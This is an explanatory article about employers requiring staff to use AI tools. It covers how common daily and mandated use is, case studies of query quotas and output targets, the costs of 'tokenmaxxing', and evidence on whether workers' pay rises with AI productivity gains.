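# Required daily use of AI at work and its effects on education, expertise and income

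## What required daily use means and how common it is

Required use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work means that an employer orders staff to use AI tools, tracks how much they use them, or makes use a condition of a good performance review. The tools are mostly generative AI programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which produce text, computer code or images from a user's description. Employers were slow to take a position on these tools. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey from October 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT appeared, half of US employees said their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbot use.

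If required daily use of AI spreads, it could change what a degree is worth, how beginners learn a profession, and how income is divided between workers and company owners. Economists have written a good deal about these effects, but most of their evidence is about which jobs AI *could* affect or about people who chose to use it. Very few have studied workers who had no choice. It is risky to apply results from volunteers to these workers, who may have to use AI even for tasks where it doesn't help.

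### Access, use and requirement

A worker has *access* to AI when the employer supplies a tool or lets staff bring their own. A worker *uses* AI when its output goes into their work, whether they typed a request or the output appeared inside another program. *Daily use* means use on every working day, whether for one chatbot question or six hours with a coding assistant. Access often goes unused. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running tracker by the US polling company Gallup, 49% of US employees worked for an organisation that had integrated AI in August 2026, but only 32% used it a few times a week or more.

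Workers can also use AI daily without being required to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida and consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour. He thinks his work would suffer without it, but apparently nobody ordered him to use it. Conversely, an office worker who must send a chatbot fifty queries a month and sends them all in one afternoon is required to use AI but does not use it daily.

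An employer can require AI use by setting a *usage target*, an amount of use that each worker must reach. The employer then needs software that logs use, and workers can meet the target with queries that serve no purpose. An employer can also make AI use a *review criterion*, which managers weigh when deciding on pay and promotion. If the criterion doesn't specify an amount, staff have to guess how much use is enough.

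Workers can also face pressure to use AI even when their employer has not ordered, counted or rewarded its use. Colleagues who use AI turn out more work, or a rival firm promises clients a shorter wait, and anyone who abstains falls behind. Strictly speaking, this is not required use. The distinction matters in practice because a union can bargain with an employer over a usage target but not over how fast a competitor works.

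### Hard cases

A law firm might require everyone to search case law in one database, which now puts an AI-written summary above the results. A lawyer who can switch the summary off, or scroll past it and read the judgments, has access to AI but isn't required to use it. If the search itself runs on AI and the firm accepts no other way of doing the research, the firm requires AI use, even if no partner thought of it that way.

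Surveys tend to miss AI use that people are not aware of, such as the AI-generated summary at the top of a Google search. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) give that example in *Mind the Gap*, which surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. They treat their figures as a lower bound because their question misses such use.

The second case is a software developer who is allowed to refuse AI but cannot meet deadlines without it. If the employer sets deadlines that a competent developer can meet only with AI, and judges staff on whether they meet them, then the developer is required to use AI even though no policy mentions it. If the deadlines come from a client who could switch to a faster firm, the developer is under competitive pressure. In either case, the developer might well describe AI use as "optional" on a questionnaire, so surveys probably undercount requirements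 imposed through deadlines.

Encouragement is harder to classify, because the person encouraging is often the person who decides on promotions. It does not count as required use here, because workers can still decline without penalty, at least in principle. Among workers who had received neither AI tools nor training from their employer, Bick and colleagues found that 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. This is a correlation, and employers may do most of their encouraging where workers would have adopted AI anyway.

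### Tasks, exposure, substitution and complementary use

Economists who study technology and jobs usually start from the *task*, a single piece of work such as preparing a tax return. An *occupation* is a set of tasks under one job title. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could help with seven of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, exposure is 70%, even in an office that bans AI.

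Exposure scores, which estimate where AI could be used, are a weak guide to who uses it and don't show who is required to. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared these scores with workers' reported use in four US survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, then asked which they did and which of those involved AI. Commonly used exposure scores accounted for between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, and people with a lot of autonomy in their jobs used it more.

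*Substitution* means that AI does a task in place of a worker. *Complementary use* means that AI raises the value of what the worker still does. For example, if AI reconciles the accounts, an accountant has time to advise more clients, and the advice becomes a more valuable part of the job. According to Bick and colleagues' summary of earlier research, tasks that a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value.

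The same use of AI can complement one person's work and substitute for another's, as when someone gives AI a task that a coworker used to do. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. In it, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor, most commonly data analysis. AI took over whole tasks less often. Among people who design software or computer systems, 57% used AI for that task, but only 10% had AI do all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, that share was below 7%.

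AI can also bring a worker new tasks. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports an earlier survey, from March 2026. Among respondents who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, 21% had started doing something new because of it, such as a data analysis that would once have required them to write code, and 27% had seen AI replace some of their existing tasks.

### Difference-in-differences

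To measure AI's effect on pay, output or hiring, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A common method is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in a group affected by AI with the change in an unaffected group.

Here is an invented example. Firm A orders daily AI use in January, and firm B leaves the choice to its staff. At firm A, the average worker finished 20 reports a month before the order and 26 after it. At firm B the average went from 18 to 21 over the same months. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the order with 6 extra reports. But output at firm B rose by 3 without any order, so the estimate is:

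(26 − 20) − (21 − 18) = 3 reports a month

All of this depends on the assumption that firm A would also have gained 3 reports had it issued no order. If firm A gave the order *because* business was already picking up, the assumption fails and the estimate is too high. Researchers therefore look at earlier years to see whether the two groups were moving in step beforehand. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues ran a check in this spirit on industries in 29 European countries. Industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in 2022–2024. They then ran the same calculation for 2015–2019, before generative AI was on the market, and found almost no relationship, as one would hope. (They still don't claim that AI caused the later growth.)

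Some of firm B's staff will be using AI voluntarily, so the 3 reports measure the effect of requiring AI use compared with leaving people free to choose. The effect of using AI compared with not using it could be much larger, or even go in the opposite direction.

### How many people use AI every day

The best figures on daily use come from Gallup, which surveys a random sample of US employees each quarter. In February 2026, 13% of the 23,717 employees surveyed used AI daily, 28% used it at least a few times a week, and 50% used it at least a few times a year (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). Gallup's figures rose to 15%, 30% and 52% in the second quarter (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*), and to 16%, 32% and 53% by August. A year earlier, Gallup had put daily use at about 10%.

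A US government survey found nearly the same level. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven job tasks as of March 2026, and that 24% of those users had used it every day in the previous week. That works out to about 13% of all workers. Among the users, 30% of men and 17% of women were daily users.

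Figures for use of any kind are much less stable, because they depend heavily on the question. In the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* (2025), from the Pew Research Center, reports that only 21% of workers said in September 2025 that at least some of their work was done with AI. These results are compatible, since someone who asks a chatbot for help every other month would count in Gallup's figure but probably not in Pew's. Federal Reserve staff compared three more surveys in a note covered by the technology news site TechInformed. The results ranged from 18% of firms to 78% of the labour force, with the higher figure counting everyone at a firm that has adopted AI. The staff attributed the range partly to differences in the unit of measurement and the wording, and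 to some respondents' wish to look up to date.

Even people who use AI regularly spend most of the working week without it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed US adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but AI assisted only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work average hours, each uses AI for a little over an hour a day.

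Bick and colleagues found that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in January and February 2026, compared with 32% across six European countries. Among those six, rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. The gap in the share of working time spent with AI was wider, with the US share about double that in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy.

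Daily use varies even more between industries than between countries. In August 2026 Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services used AI daily. In the seven other industries, the share was between 8% and 17%.

Industry is only a rough guide to occupation, since banks employ programmers and software companies employ accountants. In *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), a survey by the business website Founder Reports that gives figures by occupation, 71% of software engineers used AI daily, compared with 63% of people in marketing and 55% in IT and information security. The order is plausible, but the percentages are probably too high, because 38% of all respondents used AI daily, more than double Gallup's figure.

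### How many people must use it

No survey of required AI use matches the quality of Gallup's, and the available figures come from three commercial surveys. In April 2026, 6% of the 2,078 US workers surveyed by Founder Reports said their employer required AI use. In June, 4% of the 918 workers in Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), or about 37 people, chose the answer that they were told they must use it. In the third quarter, SurveyMonkey (2026) and CNBC found that 6% of respondents worked at a company that requires AI, 34% at one where it is optional, 55% at one with no official policy and 5% at one that bans it.

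| Survey | Date (2026) | Who answered | Use AI daily | Must use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | August | Random sample of US employees | 16% | no figure |
| U.S. Census Bureau | March | US workers, government survey | about 13% | no figure |
| SurveyMonkey | Third quarter | Workers, sample size not given | 29% | 6% |
| Omni Calculator | June | 918 US workers on Prolific | 29% | 4% |
| Founder Reports | April | 2,078 US workers on Prolific | 38% | 6% |

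Prolific is a website where people answer research questionnaires for money. Its members are at ease with computers, and both surveys that recruited there found about twice as much daily AI use as Gallup did, or more. If Prolific members are also more likely than other workers to have employers that require AI use, then the 4–6% estimate is too high for the country as a whole.

Softer wording produces higher figures. In Omni Calculator's sample of 918 people, 4% were told they must use AI, 22% had official tools they were "expected to use", and 26% had leaders who strongly encouraged AI without requiring it. Asked how being expected to use AI made them feel, only 38% said that nobody expected it of them, though some of the rest were surely answering hypothetically. Depending on the wording, the share required or expected to use AI is therefore 4%, 22% or as much as 62%. Someone whose manager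 considers AI use in performance reviews could reasonably have been counted in any of the three.

These three surveys are weak evidence, but in each of them daily users far outnumber workers required to use AI. Even if every worker under a requirement used AI daily, about four-fifths or more of the daily users in each survey would have no formal requirement from their employer. None of the surveys included a question about whether the requirement was for daily use.

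It is not yet true that a large share of the workforce must use AI every day. About one US employee in six uses AI daily, and perhaps one in twenty is explicitly required to use it at any frequency. The claim comes closest to being true in software engineering, followed by marketing and IT, where daily use may already be the norm, though how much of it is compulsory is unknown. It is furthest from true in personal services and manual work, where Bick and colleagues found the least AI use of any kind. Daily use among US employees has been growing by about six percentage points a year, and at that pace would reach a third of them in 2029. A wave of mandates could bring that date forward, as could competitive pressure, which none of these surveys measures.

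## What changes when use is compulsory

Employers have made AI compulsory in several ways. Early in 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told senior staff that promotion would require "regular adoption" of AI tools, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). Shopify, which makes software for online shops, calls effective AI use a basic expectation of every employee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt its AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Shopify and Coinbase as part of a growing trend.

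Some Chinese employers set quotas for AI's share of the finished work. *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, describes an internet company in Shenzhen where one department expects AI to write more than 80% of each programmer's code. Software measures the share, and a low one can hurt that quarter's review. At a company that designs cartoon characters, AI had to generate at least 40% of the images each month, and each designer's workload doubled, to 18 AI-made stickers a week. One animator there generated 50 or 60 pictures for every one she could publish. Her boss walked past the desks each afternoon to check that people had AI open on their screens.

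Companies have reasons besides higher output to require AI use. According to Huxiu, much of the pressure comes from managers who fear being left behind, and companies that sell AI also want to show customers that their own staff rely on it.

### The argument for a mandate

Managers who do hope for more output are relying, more or less openly, on an argument like this:

1. AI raises the output of people who use it.
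2. Many workers hold back out of habit or fear.
3. An order overcomes their reluctance.
4. So an order raises output.

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from volunteers and from experiments that gave people access to a tool. He and colleagues cite experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI, and another in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the tools of early 2025. Outside programming, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, cite a study of customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 15% on average with AI, and by about 36% among novices. They also cite a trial in which management consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a task that was beyond its abilities. Models have improved a great deal since those trials, so the first premise is now true of more tasks, but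 still not of all the tasks that a blanket order covers.

The second premise is well supported, but reluctance to use AI is not always a mistake. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI, and the quality of the work played no part in their judgement. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. Someone who avoids AI for fear of looking lazy may therefore be right about how the boss would react. Fear of replacement also has some basis. The animator in Huxiu's article lost her job shortly after she trained an AI assistant to draw her character reliably, and another worker admitted to leaving AI's mistakes uncorrected so that it would not learn to do the job.

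An order to use AI addresses neither of these reasons. This is the problem with the third premise, where "overcomes" could mean either that reluctant workers open the tool or that they use it as well as a willing colleague would. An employer can check from a log whether workers open the tool, but output rises only if they use it that well.

### Why volunteers' gains may not carry over

People who choose to use AI tend to have work that suits it or a knack for using it, and they can skip it when it doesn't help. If researchers measure the gain among these people and apply it to everyone, the estimate may be wrong because of *selection*, which here means that the trait that led someone to volunteer may also be why that person gained.

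Here is an invented example. A firm has 100 workers who all produce the same amount. Forty of them volunteer to use AI, and their output rises by 10%. The firm then orders the other 60 to use it, and theirs rises by 2%. The average gain is:

(40 × 10% + 60 × 2%) ÷ 100 = 5.2%

A manager who had extrapolated from the volunteers would have expected a 10% gain. The total gain was 5.2%, but 4 percentage points of that was the volunteers' contribution, which would have come without the order. The order therefore added only 1.2 points, and could have added less if it pushed the volunteers into using AI on tasks where they had sensibly avoided it.

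But the reluctant workers could also gain the most. Suppose the 60 held back because they wrongly believed the tool was useless, or because nobody gave them time to learn it. Their output barely changes for the first few months, then settles 15% above where it began. The average gain is then 13%, and 9 points of that come from the order. The volunteers gain 10% in both versions, so a manager can't tell from a study of volunteers alone which version is true.

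Experiments that give a tool to some workers and not to others only partly solve this. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service operation, where some of the agents who received an AI tool never used it. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of having access separately from the effect of use. In its simplest form, the method divides the effect of access by the share of people who took up the tool because they were offered it. If access raises average output by 3% and 60% take up the tool, then using it raises their output by 5%, assuming that access makes no difference to people who ignore it. The method gives no estimate for the other 40%, who are the people a mandate is supposed to reach.

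Researchers can only learn how AI affects people who avoid it by requiring them to use it. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes how a team including Cao Xinyu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong did this at an online education company in China. The company had an AI tool that suggested a teacher for each prospective student's trial class. Sales staff used it for only about 20% of students, mostly those who were unlikely to sign up anyway. Simply comparing students with and without the tool would therefore have made it look worse than it was.

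The researchers studied 171 sales staff for three weeks. They required one group to use the tool, barred a second from using it, and let a third choose. The tool did about as well as the staff at turning trial students into customers, and required much less effort from them. Afterward, people who had been required to use the tool were more likely to keep using it. Those whose results had improved most used it most, and were more willing to use it for promising students. Cao argues that habit alone would have affected everyone in much the same way, so people must have changed their minds about the tool.

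Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* makes a general case for temporary mandates. The researchers' experiment is good evidence for the third premise, at least for this tool. It does not show that reluctant workers gain most, because the tool saved effort without winning more customers. The order was also unusually sensible, because it tied AI to a real task, one teacher for one student, and ended after three weeks.

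### A target of 200 queries a month

Some employers track AI use by counting the queries staff send. The most detailed evidence on this kind of usage target comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a large medical-device company in China. On 1 March 2025 the company gave its non-production staff an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes when searching by hand. But by the end of the month only 14.8% of staff had sent it any queries.

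On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and repeat offenders would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. The share of staff who had ever used the assistant tripled to 46% by the end of April and reached 59.1% by the end of June, so about two-fifths had still not sent a single query after three months. Every branch got the order on the same day, so there is no comparison group, but it is hard to think of anything else that could have caused such a fast rise in April.

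The researchers could read the full text of every query, which is rare, and what they found looks a lot like box-ticking:

- In 12% of the monthly totals of people who used the assistant at all, the count was exactly 200. In 95% it was 220 or less.
- Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7–8%.
- 31% of queries either repeated one that the same person had already sent that month or had nothing to do with work.

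The 31% figure is probably too low. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one, so they would have missed an employee who changed a word each time. They used a language model to classify whether queries were about work, and its classifications closely matched those of human judges on a sample of 1,000.

In July 2025, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target to 100. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight switched later in the year, and fifteen were still enforcing 200 in December. Because the branches differed in whether and when they switched, the researchers could use difference-in-differences, comparing employees in branches that had switched with those in branches that had not yet switched.

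Under the lower target, the average employee sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a fall of 30%. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by fewer than 3, a change that is not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a fall of up to 14. Queries with the top score for relevance to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month. Staff still aimed for the target, and 11% of active users' monthly totals were now exactly 100, but more people exceeded it.

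The target wasted the time of willing users as well. When it fell, employees who had tried the assistant before the order cut back by about 53 queries a month, compared with 23 for everyone else. About 38 of the 53 were repeated or off-task.

Gong and colleagues could observe individual results only for sales staff, a little over 500 people in eight branches. These employees' monthly sales rose by 7% under the lower target, though chance may have inflated the figure, since the plausible range runs from 1% to 14%. Spending less time on wasted queries seems to explain only a small part of the rise. Sales staff sent about 28 fewer wasted queries a month, and in the same data each one fewer goes with about 0.025% more sales. That would come to 0.7%, a tenth of the rise, although the correlation is a crude guide. The researchers suggest other explanations, such as less of a rush to fill the quota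 at the end of the month, when it might crowd out sales work.

Nobody assigned the branches to their targets at random. Those that switched and those that didn't were similar beforehand and had similar sales trends, which makes the comparison more credible, but eight branches is a small number. The study also compares only a high target with a lower one, because no branch abolished the target. The original order may have reduced sales by 7%, and lowering the target may only have reversed that loss. The results therefore support only the conclusion that 200 queries was too many here, not that 100 was better than none.

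Workers elsewhere have faked AI use to satisfy their employers. Huxiu describes employees who made up AI achievements for a daily report because their work didn't fit the required format, and others who wrote a plan themselves but said it was AI's so that a manager would approve it. Asking staff whether AI helps won't necessarily reveal this. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that workers feel pressed to use AI even when it slows them down, and that they exaggerate how much it has helped them.

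### A target of twice the output

An employer can demand results instead of counting queries. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. He and colleagues had access to the company's records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and it is *merged* when it becomes part of the product.

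This was an output target, and the developers decided whether to use AI and how much. Of the 564 in the main analysis, 113 never did. The study is therefore about voluntary use under pressure from management, and it still has the selection problem, because early adopters were already submitting far more changes than their colleagues before they started using the tools.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little of this increase came immediately after the order. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The heaviest quarter of users tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. If workers under a usage target do the minimum, like the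 light users here, their output will probably rise little. But high output may lead to heavy AI use rather than result from it, because developers who are getting a lot done have more occasions to use AI.

The rest of the doubling arrived in early 2026 for all developers at about the same time, whether they used AI or not. Better models, automated code checking or something unrelated could have caused it. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old output, and even the lower figure is not secure. Two stricter statistical methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, and the second could be zero. (The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.)

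AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. A company whose engineers mostly maintain old systems should still expect a smaller gain than this company got.

Somebody had to check all the new code. The company's total volume of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped largely by handing the checking to AI as well. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. (Those comments are also one of the ways in which junior developers learn.)

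Merged changes are a poor measure of productivity, which is the value of what people produce relative to the time and money spent producing it. A merged change may add a feature that no customer wants. The count also leaves out design work, meetings, mentoring, reviewers' hours and the bill for the tools. Mistakes can raise it, since a developer who introduces a bug and then fixes it has two changes merged instead of one. Bug fixes grew faster than other changes, to 2.6 times their earlier level, and the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or introduced by AI.

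The researchers looked for signs that developers were gaming the target and mostly found none. If developers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces, the typical code change would have shrunk, but it grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. Developers were therefore probably writing more working code, though longer changes could also mean wordier code.

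A pull request is harder to fake than a chatbot query because a reviewer has to approve it. Review becomes a weaker check as reviewers run short of time, and the target was using up their time. He et al. regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since the company was keen on AI, had plenty of new code and put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

### Employers that changed course

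AI companies generally charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. In early 2026, many technology executives nonetheless treated high token use as a mark of a good employee, and people called the practice of using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, said that an engineer on $500,000 a year should be using $250,000 worth of tokens. At Meta, according to Huxiu, an employee built a ranking of the 250 heaviest users. Staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, 281 billion of them under one person's name. The ranking came down two days after news of it got out.

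*Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that tokenmaxxing was going out of fashion by the summer because costs were rising without a similar rise in productivity. Meta, Uber and AT&T capped employees' AI use, and Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of its own, according to Constantin (2026) in *Tokenminimizing*. Adobe and Atlassian were also cutting back, according to Bellamy (2026) in *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers*. Accenture had tied promotion to AI use in February, but by June it was telling staff not to spend tokens on simple jobs such as turning a PDF into slides. *Компанії забороняють співробітникам розтринькувати бюджет ШІ для виконання дрібних завдань* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on a leaked recording, describes an Accenture executive complaining that AI costs had become very unpredictable.

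Most of these companies were limiting spending on AI, not making its use optional. An Accenture consultant could be under pressure to use AI to get promoted, but also to use less of it to stay within budget. Some workers also seem to have kept padding their usage after the rankings ended. Months after Amazon dropped its leaderboard, it was still telling workers to stop, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026).

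In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers were still requiring staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) reprints much of the article, which quotes Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford. He thinks that a mandate may raise productivity at first, but that employees come to feel devalued and then look for ways to meet the requirement without thinking.

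This is roughly the reverse of what happened at the education company, where people were reluctant at first but became more willing later. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes interviews that Karunakaran and two colleagues held with 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. Those who had to use AI said their work had lost its meaning and they had little desire to learn new skills. Interviews can show how people feel about a mandate but not how it affects their output. The two sets of findings may still be compatible, since the sales staff who kept using the tool were mainly those who had seen their own results improve.

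The same researchers also followed two similar divisions of the law firm for nearly two years. In one, the manager presented an AI drafting tool to paralegals as a way to work faster. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather be doing. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more. They also got formal training, weekly lunches to swap tips, and time to experiment, so the manager's choice of words can't account for all of the difference. More use also doesn't necessarily mean better work, as the medical-device company found.

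### What AI use costs the employer

Bellamy reports that one company's AI bill reached $15 million a month. Cost per person is a more useful figure. He and his colleagues found that the software company's spending on its main coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twenty times as much. Output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level over the same period, so the tool's cost per code change rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. That figure excludes the company's other coding tool and all of the reviewers' time.

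If a developer's wages and overheads come to $15,000 a month, spending $856 on AI adds just under 6% to the cost of employing them, and the employer needs about 6% more output of the same value to break even. The software company very probably got that. A firm whose reluctant workers produce 2% more, as in the invented example, would lose money on them at that price.

Some employers leave the bill to their staff. Huxiu cites a programmer at a small Chinese company who buys tokens out of his own wages, at a time when heavy use costs between 500 and 1,000 yuan a month. The efficiency gain went to the company, he complained, and his workload was no lighter. (Who keeps the gain in general is a question about pay.)

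Reluctant workers would use AI very little if they had the choice, which would keep their employer's bill down. A usage target removes that saving. A pointless query wastes the worker's time, and if the employer pays by the token rather than a flat fee per user, it also adds to the bill.

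## Who keeps the productivity gain

The Chinese programmer who bought his own tokens complained that all the benefit went to his company. Economists call the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as pay *wage pass-through*. If AI raises the value of a worker's weekly output by $50 and her weekly pay rises by $10, pass-through is 20%. Researchers often compare percentage changes instead, so a 1% raise after a 4% rise in output counts as 25% pass-through.

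### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose a payroll clerk uses AI to do 40 hours' work in 39. The spare hour could end up in several places:

- She goes home early on the same weekly pay and keeps the gain as free time.
- She does an extra hour of work and gets a raise for it.
- She does the extra work for the same pay, and the gain becomes profit.
- Her firm has 40 such clerks, who together save a full working week, so it doesn't replace the next one to leave. It keeps that clerk's salary.
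- Rival firms save the same hour and cut their prices. Her firm has to follow, and the customers gain.
- She spends the hour checking the AI's output, and there is no gain to share.

People mostly use the time AI saves them to do more work. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that 85% of AI users in a Danish survey spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% on more of the same task, and fewer than 10% on extra breaks or leisure. (Some gave more than one answer.) Since so few workers take the gain as free time, most can benefit only if their pay goes up.

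Theory predicts that workers in a competitive labour market get paid for a productivity gain only if they could take it to another employer. A copywriter who taught herself to work faster with a chatbot that anyone can buy is worth more to rival firms too, so her employer has to match their offers. If she works faster because of a system her employer built, she loses that speed when she quits, so rivals have no reason to offer her more. An employer that requires AI usually supplies the tool and often the training. By this theory, its workers would get a smaller share of the gain than people who learned to use AI on their own.

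### The pay premium for AI skills

A skill earns extra pay while it is scarce. If one bookkeeper in ten can get an AI tool to match invoices reliably, firms will bid against each other for that person. A mandate makes the skill common sooner. Once every bookkeeper has to learn it to keep the job, a firm can turn down anyone who asks for more pay and hire the next applicant, even though the skill is as useful as before.

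*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found signs of both stages in US data from Revelio, which compiles online CVs and job advertisements. Workers who listed generative AI skills on their professional profiles had starting pay about 8–9% higher than other people hired by the same firm for the same occupation in the same city. But starting pay was 1.2–1.5% lower for each additional 10 percentage points of the workforce that had these skills.

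Taken literally, these figures imply that starting pay would be 11–14% lower where everyone had AI skills, which would more than cancel the 8–9% premium for having them. This extrapolates far beyond the data, in which only 0.5% of workers on average listed such a skill. The premium also doesn't measure what someone would gain by taking an AI course, since people who list AI skills might have earned more anyway.

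### Whether people who use AI earn more

The Danish study shows how misleading this kind of comparison can be. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks, in late 2023 and again a year later. They invited 115,000 workers each time, and about 25,000 answered. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation.

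The study mainly concerns voluntary use. In the 2024 survey, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged AI chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 6% said it banned them. The survey had no "required" option, so workers who had to use chatbots probably chose "encouraged".

AI users with an encouraging employer earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users about 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compare this to a dispute over whether using a computer at work raised wages. The economist Alan Krueger reported in 1993 that people who used a computer at work earned more, and John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke pointed out in 1997 that people who used a pencil at work also earned more.

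The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, and found that users' earnings and hours had changed no differently from non-users' since November 2022. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The researchers also did not detect any effect among daily users, among people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or at employers that encouraged AI, bought staff a chatbot and trained them to use it. Teachers gained nothing, perhaps because of central pay agreements, but software developers and marketers did no better, even though their pay is much more flexible. Almost 98% of users said AI had not affected their earnings.

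Even if pay rose by no more than 2%, workers could have kept some of the productivity gain. US workers report that AI saves them 1.4–2.2% of all working hours (Meng and Chen, 2026, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*), or 3.5–5.5% per user if about two-fifths of them use AI. Suppose that Danish users saved 4% of their time and produced 4% more as a result. The study would have detected a 4% rise in pay, and its 2% limit would mean that workers kept less than half of the gain. But if they had kept a fifth, their pay would have risen by only 0.8%, too little for the study to distinguish from zero.

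There may also have been less gain to share than users thought. Workers tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, and AI also creates work. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks people described involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Teachers, for example, now spend time detecting homework written by AI. Another possibility is that workers like having AI and accept the same pay for easier work, a benefit that pay records would not show.

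Some users moved into better-paid occupations. By December 2024, users were working more than non-users in their current occupation, by about 4% of a full-time job, which means that more of them had recently switched into it. The most common destinations were IT support and office work, which don't require a licence or a particular degree. Earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but that comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, and people often switch because the new job pays more. Moving into a higher-paying occupation accounts for only about 3 of the 12 points.

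AI may have helped these people switch, or they may have turned to it because they were new to the work. Users switched about as often whether or not their employers encouraged AI use, so a mandate seems unlikely to increase switching.

The Danish records end in December 2024, when the tools were far weaker than they are now. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses a different survey to follow Danish firms to late 2025. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that reported no AI use, measuring each against its own earlier growth. By late 2025, the adopters' employment was about 11% below trend relative to the other firms because they had hired fewer people, but their wages showed no such change. The employment gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

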